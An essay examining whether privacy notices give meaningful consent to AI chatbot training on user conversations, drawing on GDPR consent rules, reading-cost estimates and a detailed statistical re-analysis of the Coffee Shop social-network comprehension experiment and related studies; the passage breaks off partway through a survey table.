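# Do privacy notices give meaningful consent to AI chatbot data use? Evidence from social networks and from chatbot users

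## What consent by privacy notice assumes

A privacy notice, or privacy policy, describes what personal data a company collects and what the company does with it. Most websites and apps have one, and so do AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer typed questions in ordinary language. In the arrangement called notice and consent, the company publishes its practices, the user clicks "I agree" or keeps using the service, and the company treats that as permission.

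In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) adopts the philosopher Heidi Hurd's description of consent as "moral magic". For example, consent turns what would be trespass in someone's house into a visit. Solove argues that consent deserves this power only when the person is informed, acts without coercion or undue manipulation, and can judge the costs and benefits. A chatbot company that cites its privacy notice as users' consent to having models trained on their conversations is relying on the notice to meet all three conditions.

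### The terms

Secondary use is the use of personal data for a purpose other than providing the service the user asked for. Examples include a social network selling its members' profiles to advertisers and a chatbot company training a model on a conversation. Training is secondary use even if it improves the service, because the user could have had the answer without it. Secondary use is separate from visibility, which is whether other people can see what the user has shared. Strangers can see a public holiday photo but cannot normally see a chat log on a company's server, however the company uses it.

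Under opt-in, a company acts only after the user agrees, such as by ticking an empty box to receive a newsletter. Opt-out lets the company act until the user objects, as when a training setting is on by default.

Comprehending a privacy notice means being able to state correctly what it says, not just having opened it or agreed to it. In *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension*, Korunovska, Kamleitner and Spiekermann (2020) distinguish two kinds of comprehension error. A user makes a privacy-unsafe error when she thinks a company isn't allowed to sell her data but the notice permits it, which can lead her to share data she would have kept back. She makes a privacy-safe error when she thinks the company is allowed to sell her data but the notice rules it out, and she may then miss out on a service she would have been happy with.

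### How a chat becomes training data

A user's message goes to the provider's computers, where the model produces a reply. The provider normally stores both under the user's account so that the user can return to the conversation. Retention refers to how long the provider keeps them, and a provider can retain chats for years without training on any of them.

If the chatbot company trains on users' conversations, engineers retrieve them from storage and filter them. Software deletes spam and duplicates. It also removes names, phone numbers and similar details, though imperfectly. Employees or contractors may read some of the chats, for instance to rate the chatbot's replies.

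The next step is the training itself. A language model is a very large set of numbers, often many billions, that determine which word or fragment of a word it produces next. In one common kind of training, a program gives the model the beginning of a text, compares the model's prediction with the words that actually followed, and shifts the numbers very slightly to make those words more probable. In another kind, the program uses the ratings to shift the numbers towards the sort of reply that people preferred. The program repeats these adjustments over an enormous quantity of text. Each conversation used in training contributes small changes across the whole set of numbers, so the model contains no file of the conversation that an engineer could look up and erase. However, models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

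A user who meets a phrase such as "to improve our models" in a notice has to supply most of this sequence unaided.

### From notice to choice

A privacy notice produces informed agreement only if the user sees it, reads it, understands it, remembers it, weighs it against the benefits of the service, and can act on the conclusion. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) describes most of these steps. It deals mainly with security messages such as browser warnings, but it also covers privacy policies. In the framework, the user must notice the message and attend to it for long enough, understand it and learn what to do about it, and later remember it and recognise when it applies. Weighing and acting correspond roughly to what Cranor calls the user's intentions and capabilities. She offers the framework as a checklist and warns against treating it as strictly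 linear, because people skip and repeat steps.

Each step can fail on its own. The notice may be a tiny link at the foot of a page, but people also miss prominent ones. In a 2004 e-commerce experiment by Metzger, described by Korunovska and colleagues, about a third of participants failed to notice a prominently displayed policy. As for reading, Solove cites research in which only one or two of every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and a study by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler in which an "I agree" box beside the terms raised readership by just 1%. People can also misunderstand a notice after reading every word, and about half of the users in the 2020 social-network experiment misunderstood a notice of a few lines.

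Remembering the terms matters more for a chatbot than for a one-off purchase, because users keep sharing information after they accept. Someone who accepts the terms in January may paste in a hospital letter in June, when they would need to remember what they agreed to. Weighing the consequences is also hard, because a person can know that a company trains on chats and still have no way of estimating what might result. Even a user who remembers the terms and can weigh the consequences may find that the only alternative to accepting is to do without the service.

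The losses compound across the six steps. If 80% of the users who reach each step get past it, only about 26% (0.8⁶) complete all six. The 80% is hypothetical, but the example shows how a notice that works fairly well at every step can still fail most of its users.

Which step a study measures also matters. Page-visit records show whether people opened the notice, and eye-tracking shows whether they looked at the text. A quiz measures comprehension, but also memory if the notice is no longer on the screen. Opt-out counts measure only the last step. Solove mentions a survey in which 0.5% of bank customers had opted out of data sharing, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the rest did not mind the sharing or did not know they could opt out.

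### What the law counts as consent

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Regulators have explained these terms in detail, chiefly in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidance on the regulation.

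- **Freely given.** The person can refuse, or later withdraw, without suffering for it. A photo-editing app that works only for people who accept location tracking and behavioural advertising does not meet this condition, because editing photos requires neither.
- **Specific.** Each purpose needs its own opt-in. A cable network whose subscribers agreed to film suggestions must ask again before it lets outside advertisers target them by viewing habits. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary for organisations, gives "improving user experience" as an example of a purpose too vague to qualify.
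- **Informed.** Before asking, the company must at least tell people who it is, what it wants the data for, which data it will use and that they can withdraw, in language an average person can easily follow.
- **Unambiguous.** The person does something deliberate to agree. Silence, a pre-ticked box or merely continuing to use a website will not do.

Withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was, though withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful.

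These conditions do not cover every step in the chain equally. They are strict about the act of agreeing and the freedom to refuse, but when it comes to understanding, they mostly regulate the information the company provides. A user who reads a clear notice, misunderstands it and ticks the box would therefore seem to have given valid consent. The EDPB acknowledges that people who face many consent requests a day suffer "click fatigue" and stop reading them, and it leaves companies to find a remedy.

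European law does not always require consent either. Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another, legitimate interests, permits some uses without the person's agreement, as long as the person's interests and rights do not override the company's. So even in Europe, users may be given an opt-out instead of being asked for consent.

Consent in the United States is usually opt-out. Companies began posting privacy notices voluntarily in the late 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, encouraged this and then took action against companies that broke their published promises. Under what Solove calls notice-and-choice, the law treats people as having consented if they keep doing business with the company or fail to object, even if they never opened the notice. Congress wrote a version of this into banking law in 1999. By 2023 about a dozen states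 had passed consumer privacy laws, all of which mainly require a notice about selling data or sharing them for targeted advertising, and a right to opt out. Federal law makes exceptions for children's data, which companies need a parent's express consent to collect, and for certain uses of health records, which need the patient's express consent.

Solove thinks the European approach is far better but still inadequate, because a click proves little about what the person knew and because nobody can make a considered decision about each of thousands of organisations. He does not want to abolish consent, because some people are glad to trade data for a discount, and a law that decided in advance which uses to allow would take that choice from them.

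### The price of reading

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated what would happen if Americans once a year read the policy of every website they visited, as notice-and-choice assumes they will.

McDonald and Cranor counted the words in the policies of the 75 most popular sites. The median was 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. To estimate how many sites a person visits in a year, they used audience figures for March 2008, which suggested that an average user visited 112 different sites a month at home and 59 at work. That would make 2,052 sites over twelve months, but they reduced the total to 1,462 because people return to the same sites. At ten minutes each, reading the policies would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, with a range from 181 to 304 hours. People who skimmed a policy for the answer to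 one simple question took 6.3 minutes, which comes to 154 hours a year. McDonald and Cranor valued time at work at twice the average wage and time at home at a quarter of it, and put the national cost of full reading at $781 billion a year, when the whole American online advertising market was worth about $21 billion.

The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours instead of 244, and both figures circulate. The larger one follows from the paper's inputs and appears in Tkacik (2017), *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, where Cranor discusses the work. The least certain input is probably the number of sites. McDonald and Cranor had no annual data, so they measured how much the sites people visited repeated from week to week within a month and assumed that the same discount held over a year. That could make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, since *Nobody reads privacy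 policies*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, notes that it dates from before people carried phones with dozens of apps. The main point holds either way, because even half of 244 hours is far more than anyone spends reading privacy policies.

The call for shorter notices predates McDonald and Cranor's estimate. They discuss "layered" notices, which already existed and had a one-screen summary that linked to the full text. Korunovska and colleagues cite their work in explaining why scholars and regulators came to want short, simple and prominent notices.

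Someone who uses one chatbot every day has only one policy to read, which takes ten minutes at the 2008 rate. If such users still do not know what happens to their conversations, the burden of reading 1,462 policies can explain this only indirectly, by getting people into the habit of clicking past all of them.

### Weighing, misweighing and not weighing

A shorter notice takes less effort to read. Whether it also leads to better decisions depends on how people decide what to disclose. Korunovska and colleagues describe three accounts of how they do this.

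On the rational account, people perform a "privacy calculus". They weigh the risks of disclosure against the benefits and their trust in the company, and share when the balance is favourable. Not reading privacy notices can also be rational. McDonald and Cranor report from a small pilot study that some internet users thought their only serious risk online was losing up to $50 through a stolen credit card. For someone who believes that, reading notices for hours isn't worth the time. If this account is right, clear information that takes little effort to get should lead people to share less with companies whose terms are worse.

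A rival account accepts that people weigh the choice but doesn't assume they do it well, because mental shortcuts and screen design sway the result. *A Value-Centered Exploration of Data Privacy and Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2022) cites a 2019 study by Utz and colleagues in which more people consented to online tracking when "Agree to All" was already selected. Pre-selecting a button gives users no new information about the tracking, so it should not have affected anyone weighing the choice carefully. On this view, a clear notice may even do harm if people take its openness as a sign that the company has nothing to hide.

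The remaining possibility is that people decide what to share without considering privacy risk at all. The contents of the notice would then not affect their decision, however well it was written.

The division into three accounts is open to question. Korunovska and colleagues take it from *The privacy paradox* (Barth and de Jong, 2017), a review of 35 theories whose abstract names only two patterns, in which people either compare risks with benefits or judge the risk to be nil or negligible. Each account may also be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. But the accounts call for different remedies. If users weigh risks and benefits rationally, companies need to inform them better, whereas if they weigh them badly or not at all, protection has to come from defaults and from rules that regulators enforce. Low readership of privacy notices is consistent with all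 three accounts, so telling them apart takes an experiment that changes the terms, checks what people understood, and then records what they share.

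## The Coffee Shop experiment: a simple notice that half of users got wrong

Korunovska and colleagues at the Vienna University of Economics and Business ran an experiment of this kind with a fictional social network called Coffee Shop. They wrote four versions of its privacy policy and invited Austrian Facebook users to join, and 214 people completed the study.

### The design

Participants first answered questions about their use of Facebook. They then saw a page of mock news coverage headlined "Coffee Shop trumps Facebook. New social network reaches 2 billion users." The researchers asked them to imagine that most of their friends had already moved to Coffee Shop. Otherwise, many might have turned it down just because their friends were on Facebook. Everyone except a control group also read that the new network had "a very clear, simple, and TRANSPARENT PRIVACY POLICY".

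The policy itself came next, on a mock welcome page where participants could not avoid it. A small table with a little text set out who owned members' data, who could see it, and who could use or sell it. The 39 people in the control group saw no policy and read nothing about transparency. The researchers randomly showed the other participants one of four versions, which allowed visibility to the general public, secondary use such as selling the data, both, or neither.

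Before the experiment, 60 people rated the policy on scales from −5 to +5. On average, they rated its language 3.47 for clarity and 3.27 for plainness, and the policy 2.59 for ease of understanding. These ratings show that the policy seemed clear, but not whether people understood it correctly.

The researchers measured comprehension with a quiz that was part of the story. Coffee Shop said it wanted new members to understand their rights, and participants saw the table again and had to fill in the boxes for seeing and for using or selling, which were now empty. Anyone who was unsure could look back at the policy. The researchers counted participants as having understood only if they got everything right.

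They then said how likely they were to open an account, on a five-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly yes". The 36 people who had no intention of joining left. The others went through registration, which asked for a name, an "about me" text, a profile picture and a first status post. The researchers counted how many of these four items each person provided. They also recorded whether each person's status post was missing, a bare greeting, or something more personal.

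### How many people understood the policy

| What the policy allowed | Correct | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither public visibility nor secondary use | 28 of 52 | 54% | 40–68% |
| Secondary use only | 18 of 45 | 40% | 25–55% |
| Public visibility only | 22 of 38 | 58% | 41–74% |
| Both | 24 of 40 | 60% | 44–75% |
| All four policies | 92 of 175 | 53% | 45–60% |

The interval in the last column is the range of true rates that fits the result reasonably well. For the whole sample, it includes 50%. Korunovska and colleagues had predicted that a majority would understand a policy this simple. They rejected that prediction because 53% is statistically indistinguishable from half, which is fair. But they go too far when they later write that the majority did not understand, since slightly more than half of the sample did.

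Some of the 92 may also have guessed correctly. Only two facts differed between the policies, so someone who knew everything else and guessed those two at random would be right a quarter of the time. If we crudely assume that everyone either knew both facts or guessed both, only about 37% knew them.

The policy that allowed only secondary use did worst, at 40%, compared with 58% for the policy that allowed only public visibility. The researchers took this gap as weak support for their expectation that people understand visibility more easily. They report significance at the 10% level, but the p-value is below 10% only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the other direction. A two-sided test gives about 11%.

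That comparison also leaves out more than half of the people who saw a policy. Among all of them, 42 of the 85 people whose policy allowed secondary use filled in the whole table correctly (49%), compared with 50 of the 90 whose policy ruled it out (56%). The second group did better by six points, with an interval from about 9 points worse to 21 points better. The whole-table results therefore provide no good evidence that a secondary-use term makes a policy harder to understand.

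### Mistakes about selling ran mostly one way

Dividing the mistakes by direction gives a stronger result. Of the people whose policy said that the company could sell their data, 35% (about 30 of 85) answered that it would not. Of those whose policy ruled this out, 7% (about 6 of 90) answered that it would. The true gap is probably between 17 and 40 percentage points, so chance is a very poor explanation. Privacy-unsafe errors about secondary use were about five times as common as privacy-safe ones.

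Mistakes about visibility, by contrast, were about equally common in both directions. When the data was visible to the public, 24% of users thought it was not, and when it was not visible, 28% thought it was.

The gap between the two groups was 28 points on selling but only six points for the whole table, because people who saw a policy without secondary use made other mistakes instead. They filled in 40 tables wrongly, and only about six of those were wrong about selling. The other 34 or so were wrong about something else, presumably visibility. People whose policy allowed secondary use filled in 43 tables wrongly, and only about 13 of those were right about selling and wrong elsewhere. Korunovska and colleagues do not break the mistakes down by policy, so it is hard to say why people whose data was not for sale had more trouble with visibility.

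By the same arithmetic, about 36 of the 175 people (21%) were wrong about the selling term and about 46 (26%) were wrong about the visibility term, so people did not find selling harder than visibility overall. "Half of users misunderstood" is true for the table as a whole, but it does not mean that half were wrong about what the company could do with their data.

Participants tended to answer that the company would not sell their data. Assuming everyone gave one answer or the other, about 114 people said this, although only 90 had seen a policy that promised it. About a quarter of the 114 were wrong, compared with a tenth of the 61 or so who said the company would sell. This makes it harder to rely on a notice as consent, because people who saw nothing to object to made most of the mistakes.

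### What the task measured

Korunovska and colleagues varied whether the table included the secondary-use term, but where it appeared, it had no more emphasis than the line on visibility. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a company makes secondary use salient, meaning that it makes people notice and think about it. They expected visibility to be more salient to social network users, but this was a hypothesis about what users already tend to notice, and they did not vary it. Other researchers have run experiments that did draw people's attention to secondary use.

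*From procedures to peril* (Ebert, Fischer-Hübner and colleagues, 2026), an article on how companies should communicate privacy risk, overstates the study's findings in a different way. It cites the study as showing that many participants "did not understand the risks of secondary data use". The quiz asked who could see the data and who could use or sell it, but not what might go wrong afterwards, so somebody could have got full marks with no idea of the risks. The article argues that notices should describe possible harms as well as practices. The experiment is compatible with that argument but provides no evidence for it.

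The quiz also cannot separate misreading from forgetting. Participants filled in the table moments after seeing it, so a wrong answer could come from someone who never took in the line about selling data or from someone who read it properly and forgot it by the next page. The option of looking back should have reduced forgetting, but the researchers do not report how many people used it, and participants who were confident in a wrong answer had no reason to. The researchers acknowledge that their measure combines understanding with working memory. In the abstract of an earlier version, *The Power and Pitfalls of Transparent Privacy Policies in Social Networking Service Platforms* (Korunovska, 2019), they wrote that half of the participants "incorrectly recalled" the policy, which is closer to what participants did than "miscomprehended", the word they used in 2020.

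A user who forgets within a minute that her data can be sold is no better able to decide what to upload than one who never noticed. But the remedies differ, because clearer wording helps with misreading and a reminder at the moment of sharing helps with forgetting.

A correct answer is weak evidence of understanding, because a participant could remember which boxes had ticks and still have only a hazy idea of what selling data involves. In *Fighting the Fog*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2021) showed 364 Californians extracts from real privacy policies and asked how likely various uses of their data were. Respondents struggled partly because they did not know how to interpret terms such as "sale". Under California's privacy law, a company sells data when it passes it to another business for money or for "other valuable consideration", so a sale need not involve cash. Chen and colleagues also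 found that companies disagreed about the term. Some said they did not sell data, while others with apparently similar practices acknowledged that they might. If some of the people who ticked the right boxes in the Coffee Shop quiz thought a sale had to be for cash, the 53% figure overstates how many understood the notice.

The table format may also have influenced the result. The researchers chose a table because earlier work had argued that tables communicate privacy settings best. But in a guide to making terms and conditions easier to understand, the Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, lists summary tables among the techniques with mixed evidence. The result comes from one short table, and another equally short notice might do better or worse.

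### What changed for people who understood

Willingness to join was more closely tied to the policy's terms among people who understood them. Among the 92 people who filled in the table correctly, willingness to open an account differed between the four policies (F(3,88) = 5.23, p < .01). They were more willing when the policy allowed neither public visibility nor secondary use than when it allowed both. Among the 83 who got the table wrong, willingness did not differ significantly between the policies.

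Bad terms made people less enthusiastic, but few of those who understood their policy refused to register. The group sizes in the paper show that all 28 people who understood the most protective policy registered, as did 20 of the 24 who understood that the public could see their data and the company could sell it.

Most of the effect on people's willingness to join came from visibility. Secondary use, such as the company selling their data, lowered willingness only when the public could not see the data.

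Secondary use had even less effect on what people disclosed. Among those who understood their policy, the share who wrote a personal status was 54% when the policy allowed neither practice, 41% when it allowed only secondary use, 32% when it allowed only public visibility and 30% when it allowed both. In a regression on these posts, visibility had a significant effect (β = −0.83, p < .05), but secondary use did not (β = −0.35). Secondary use made no difference to the number of items uploaded.

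This doesn't establish that people are indifferent to having their data sold. The 41% is seven people out of 17, and the drop from 54% is in the direction one would expect if people minded. Groups this small make it easy to miss a moderate effect. But the experiment gives no positive evidence that people who know about secondary use hold anything back because of it.

Looking only at participants who understood their policy can also mislead, because the experiment randomized which policy they saw, not whether they understood it. Suppose some participants assume the worst of any company, others assume the best, and neither group reads very closely. The suspicious ones will tend to be right about the most invasive policy, and the trusting ones about the most protective. Those who "understood" the invasive policy would then be warier than those who "understood" the protective one, so the two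 groups would differ in their eagerness to join even if the table had influenced nobody.

The pattern would then reverse among people who got the table wrong, since those who misread the invasive policy would be the trusting ones. Korunovska and colleagues do report that uploads trended the other way in this group. They take the results as a sign that people act sensibly on terms they have understood. That may well be right, but this kind of sorting would produce much the same results.

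Comparing everyone who saw a policy reduces this problem. In an analysis of all 175 people that included comprehension as a factor, public visibility lowered willingness to join, but the effect was barely significant (F(1,167) = 3.98, p < .05). The researchers report no such overall effect for secondary use.

### Did people unwittingly upload more?

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, users who faced secondary use remembered the policy as friendlier than it was and "unwittingly uploaded more data". The directional result supports the claim about memory, but the claim about uploading has very little evidence.

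To test it, one would compare uploads by the 30 or so people who missed the selling term with uploads by those who noticed it. Korunovska and colleagues don't report this comparison. They divide participants by whether they got the whole table right, so the people counted as having misunderstood include some who made the cautious mistake of thinking the public could see their data.

The statistics they do report are weak. Among people who understood, the number of items uploaded did not differ significantly across the four policies (F(3,80) = 0.87). The researchers then compared only the most protective policy with the most invasive one and found that people tended to upload more under the protective policy. This difference is again significant at the 10% level only in a one-sided test, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.18. Their one clearly significant result on uploads involves visibility,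 and they say that secondary use made no difference to the number of uploads.

People who misunderstood were also more likely to refuse to join. Of the 83 who got the table wrong, 23 refused (28%), compared with 8 of the 92 who got it right (9%). The upload figures exclude everyone who refused, although they uploaded nothing. Among those who joined, 32% of the people who had misunderstood wrote a personal status, compared with about 40% of those who had understood. Neither difference suggests that people who misunderstood shared more than they otherwise would have.

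Some people did upload data under terms they had misunderstood, but "unwittingly" also suggests that they would have held back if they had known. The best available evidence of what they would have done is the behaviour of people who did understand the terms, and secondary use hardly changed what those people disclosed. So the misunderstanding may not be why the others uploaded their data.

The abstract of the 2019 version does not make that claim. It says that people "self-censored" when they knew the public could see their data and that they were less sensitive to secondary use. The figures support this description better.

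### Why people assumed that their data would not be sold

Korunovska and colleagues suggest habit, misplaced trust and wishful thinking as possible explanations, and leave it to further research to decide between them. But their data already provide some evidence about which are more likely.

According to the argument from habit, social networks have taught people to think of privacy as who can see what. Facebook's three privacy options at the time covered who could see a member's posts, contact her and look her up, and seven of Twitter's eight privacy options concerned visibility. People used to these settings might overlook a line about selling. This fits the rarity of privacy-safe errors, because people who never think about selling are unlikely to imagine a sale that the policy ruled out. But the habit should also have helped people understand the line about visibility, and slightly more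 people got that line wrong than the one about selling.

Trust is a plausible explanation because the researchers made a deliberate effort to create it. Participants had just read that Coffee Shop was clear and transparent and was beating Facebook, and some may have taken this openness as a sign of decent terms. But everyone who saw a policy also read these claims, so there is no group to compare them with. General trust should also have led people to believe that the public could not see their data, but their mistakes about visibility went in both directions.

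Wishful thinking has the same difficulty, and it should be most common among people who want to join. But people who got the table wrong were less willing to join than people who got it right. This isn't decisive, because some of those who got it wrong thought the policy was worse than it was, which may have put them off.

A narrower version of these ideas fits the results better. The researchers quote Kirsten Martin's observation, from a 2015 study, that users "project their privacy expectations onto the privacy notice". If people differ over whether posts on a new social network are public, some of those who don't read carefully will wrongly think posts are public, and others will wrongly think they are private. If most of them assume that a company won't sell their data, their mistakes about selling will be to think it doesn't when it does. This would explain all four error rates without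 assuming that people are especially likely to overlook secondary use. But it is a guess, because the paper doesn't report what participants expected before they saw the table.

The error may instead come from the quiz. The researchers describe the task as "replicating the actual ticks". If a tick meant that the company could sell the data and an empty box meant that it could not, anyone who skipped the box would be counted as wrongly believing that the company could not sell it. But the researchers also write that people "clicked that" the company would not sell their data, which sounds more like a deliberate answer.

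Research on questionnaires gives some reason for this worry. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), in *Does "Yes or No" on the Telephone Mean the Same ...*, report that people endorse significantly more options when they must answer yes or no to each one than when they tick whatever applies. The Pew Research Center (2019) compared the two formats in an experiment with 4,581 American adults and notes that the formats sometimes produce very different estimates. However, Lewis and Sauro (2023), in *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, found no difference when both formats appeared as grids, which are closer to the Coffee Shop table. In surveys like these, people answer questions about themselves, so none of the results applies directly to copying out a policy.

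The visibility answers are a better check, because they come from the same people doing the same task. If skipped boxes were the main cause of the errors, people would have left the public visibility box empty when the policy allowed it far more often than they ticked it when the policy didn't. Instead, they wrongly ticked it slightly more often than they wrongly left it empty (28% against 24%). The scores for whole tables also suggest that skipping wasn't the main cause. A participant who left both boxes empty would have been right about the policy that allowed neither practice, yet people did no better on that policy (54%) than on the one that allowed both (60%).

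Skipped boxes could still account for part of the 35% who missed the selling term. That share is not far above the 24% who missed public visibility, and the gap could be chance. The contrast is sharper among the opposite errors, where 28% wrongly thought the policy allowed public visibility but only 7% wrongly thought it allowed selling. Whatever produced the lean away from expecting a sale, it shows up at least as much in how rarely people wrongly suspected one as in how often they missed one.

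### Sample, power and misprints

A market research company drew the participants from an online panel of more than 30,000 Austrian internet users. Of the 587 who opened the survey, 99 stopped at the first page and 143 had no Facebook account. Of the remaining 345, 88 failed one of two attention checks, which included instructions such as to click "rarely", and 43 dropped out. The second check came after participants had seen their policy, so the exclusions could have made the randomly assigned groups less comparable, although the final groups were similar in age, gender and education. Korunovska and colleagues caution that privacy norms vary between cultures and that the result may not hold outside Austria.

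The control group is a poor benchmark. Its members saw no policy, took no quiz and heard nothing about transparency, and they found the idea of moving to Coffee Shop less realistic than the other participants did. If they behaved differently, any of these could be the reason.

The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects across five groups, but in their main analyses of behaviour they split people further by whether they understood the policy. With 84 people spread over four policies, a study has a good chance of detecting only effects that statisticians would call large. The pooled comparison of 85 people with 90 would reliably detect a true difference in comprehension of about 21 points but could easily miss one of 10. Most of the null results are therefore weak evidence of no effect. Mistakes about selling leaned in one direction strongly enough to be detected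 even with so few people.

Several of the printed figures are wrong. The paper gives the interval for overall comprehension as 46% to 71%, but 92 out of 175 gives the 45% to 60% shown above. The row on status posts by people who misunderstood adds up to 110%, so the 32% quoted earlier may be a misprint. The completion rate should be 62%, not 64%. The paper reports a chi-squared value of 13.8 for the skew in mistakes about selling, but the percentages imply a value closer to 22, which would make the result stronger. The standard deviation for age is 4.5 years around a mean of 40, which is hard to believe for a sample meant to represent Austrian internet users. None of these problems changes a main finding, but they are a reason not to rely on the marginal ones.

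In most respects, the experiment made the policy easier to understand than it would be in ordinary life. Everyone in the final sample had passed two attention checks. The policy fitted into one table, and nobody had to look for it. Everyone who saw it also knew before leaving the quiz page that the company wanted proof of understanding, a requirement the researchers suggest testing as a safeguard in its own right. Ordinary users of a network with a full-length policy would presumably do worse. However, Coffee Shop was imaginary, and some participants might have read more carefully if a real company had been about to get their data.

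## Other experiments on reading, wording and prior belief

Only 175 people filled in the Coffee Shop table, and they all saw much the same version. Other researchers have used different notices and different people to study whether people read notices, whether clearer wording helps, and what people believe beforehand.

### How long people look at a notice

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service required members to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed NameDrop to share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. A "quick join" button let students accept the separate privacy policy without opening it, and 74% used it. Those who opened the policy spent about 75 seconds on a text that takes half an hour to read. Students could not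 skip the terms of service, but they spent an average of only 51 seconds on them. The researchers report that 98% missed the clauses about children and data sharing.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch later repeated the study with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, a group that tells pollsters it worries about privacy. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) reports that 78% skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service now required users to give up a kidney instead of a child, and four people mentioned it. The same participants said they had spent more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they joined, so surveys that ask people how much they read probably overstate it greatly.

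The figures for missed clauses are less reliable than they look, because the researchers asked participants an open question about their concerns and counted a clause as missed if the answer didn't mention it. Someone who noticed the kidney clause but didn't mention it because they took it for a joke would count as having missed it. In the 2022 study, 83 people refused the terms of service, and most of them either had some other reason or did not type the real one. The privacy policy also contained a clause that let NameDrop switch on members' cameras and microphones. Only one of the 500 participants mentioned it, but 388 had never opened the policy.

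The reading times are better evidence. The terms of service were 4,741 words long, and 72% of the older participants spent a minute or less on them. At 250 words a minute, a person could read at most about a twentieth of the text in that time.

Displaying a policy instead of linking to it gets more people to look. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an eye-tracking experiment by Steinfeld (2016), who gave one group a tick box with a link to the policy and showed another group the policy itself. Almost 80% of the 64 people in the link group ticked the box without opening the link. People shown the policy looked at it for close to a minute, long enough to read a little over half of its 451 words.

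Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, tracked the eyes of 48 people, mostly university students, as they signed up to a mock social network with a policy of about 2,000 words. Average looking times in the three groups were six to eight seconds. The published p-values suggest that this is the time per section, which would make about a minute for all nine sections. Reading the whole policy would take eight minutes.

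On average, people spent roughly a minute on a text, whether it had 451 words, 2,000 words or NameDrop's 4,741. The studies differ too much to establish a rule, but if people have a fairly fixed amount of time for a notice, they will take in a larger share of a shorter one. *Bolder Is Better* cites a consistent result from an experiment with a fictitious social network, where participants recalled more from a policy of about 300 words than from one of about 2,000.

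The Coffee Shop table was even shorter, so length cannot explain much of the participants' difficulty. They also went over its contents again in the quiz.

### Whether better wording helps

Regulators often ask companies to write privacy disclosures more clearly. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested the effect of clearer writing with an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw one of six versions of a disclosure. All six had the same terms, but they ranged from one that used every recommended technique, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language, to one that used none. A control group saw a blank screen.

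The techniques had little or no effect on whether people understood the disclosure, what rights they expected to have, or how willing they were to share personal information. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, an account of the conference where the two presented their results, quotes Chilton as saying that the clearest version openly told people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies. He added, "People were very pleased with our policy." People who had seen a blank screen were also satisfied.

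Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that mandatory disclosure does not work. He and Chilton feared that readers would distrust a result that matched his published views, so they sent their draft to colleagues before collecting any data. That makes selective reporting less of a worry. But people who answer surveys for a large market research firm may trust it enough to ignore any notice it shows them.

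Layout had no clear effect on knowledge either. Xiao and colleagues compared continuous text, collapsible sections, and collapsible sections with a one-sentence preview of each. Participants found the plain collapsible version more satisfying than continuous text (7.25 against 5.12), but knowledge test scores did not differ significantly between layouts. With only about 16 people per layout, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

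Participants in that study answered 63% of the questions correctly. The Coffee Shop participants did better on single terms, where they were right 74% to 79% of the time. Their 53% score is lower because it counts only the people who got a whole table right. The 63% is an average across questions with very different results. Of the participants, 87.5% were right about personalised advertising, but only 27.1% were right about two-factor authentication, a login check that uses a second proof of identity. Most people who use social networks have seen personalised advertising and could have answered that question without reading the policy. Nobody took the test without seeing the policy, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 63% came from reading.

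Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, give stronger evidence that people answer from what they already believe. They showed large, census-weighted samples of Americans short excerpts from the policies of Facebook, Google and Yahoo. Some people read vague excerpts, including passages that courts had judged too unclear to notify users of what the companies were doing. Others read explicit descriptions of the same practices, such as Google's automated analysis of email content. The researchers then asked whether agreeing to the policy would permit the practice.

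The two groups gave the same answers. Whichever version they read, people generally thought they had authorised the practice, even though they found it intrusive. Many had read the excerpts closely, so inattention is not the obvious explanation. According to the law school's account, Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers concentrate on the words of a policy, while other people rely on their experience and what they already believe about companies.

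These people erred in the opposite direction from those in the Coffee Shop. If a court had found that a policy did not authorise a practice, someone who thought it did was making a privacy-safe error. If readers simply tended to trust companies, they should have erred in the same direction here as in the Coffee Shop.

### What people expect before they read

The two results are compatible if readers who don't take in a term assume the policy says what they expect. Many people already assumed that Google and Facebook do intrusive things with their data. Coffee Shop was new to everyone, so participants may have relied on a general idea of what a privacy policy is for.

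Americans often misunderstand what a privacy policy is. A policy can say almost anything, including that the company shares data freely. In *Persistent Misperceptions*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) gathered six national surveys of internet users from 2003 to 2015, five from the University of Pennsylvania and one from Pew. Each survey gave respondents a false statement, typically that a website with a privacy policy will not share users' information with other companies without their permission. Between 54% and 73% of those who gave an answer accepted it.

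These percentages leave out people who were unsure. Three of the surveys used nearly the same wording, and their sample sizes make it possible to recalculate their percentages with those people included.

| Survey | Wrong, among those who gave an answer | Wrong, among everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 73% | 62% |
| 2012 | 65% | 53% |
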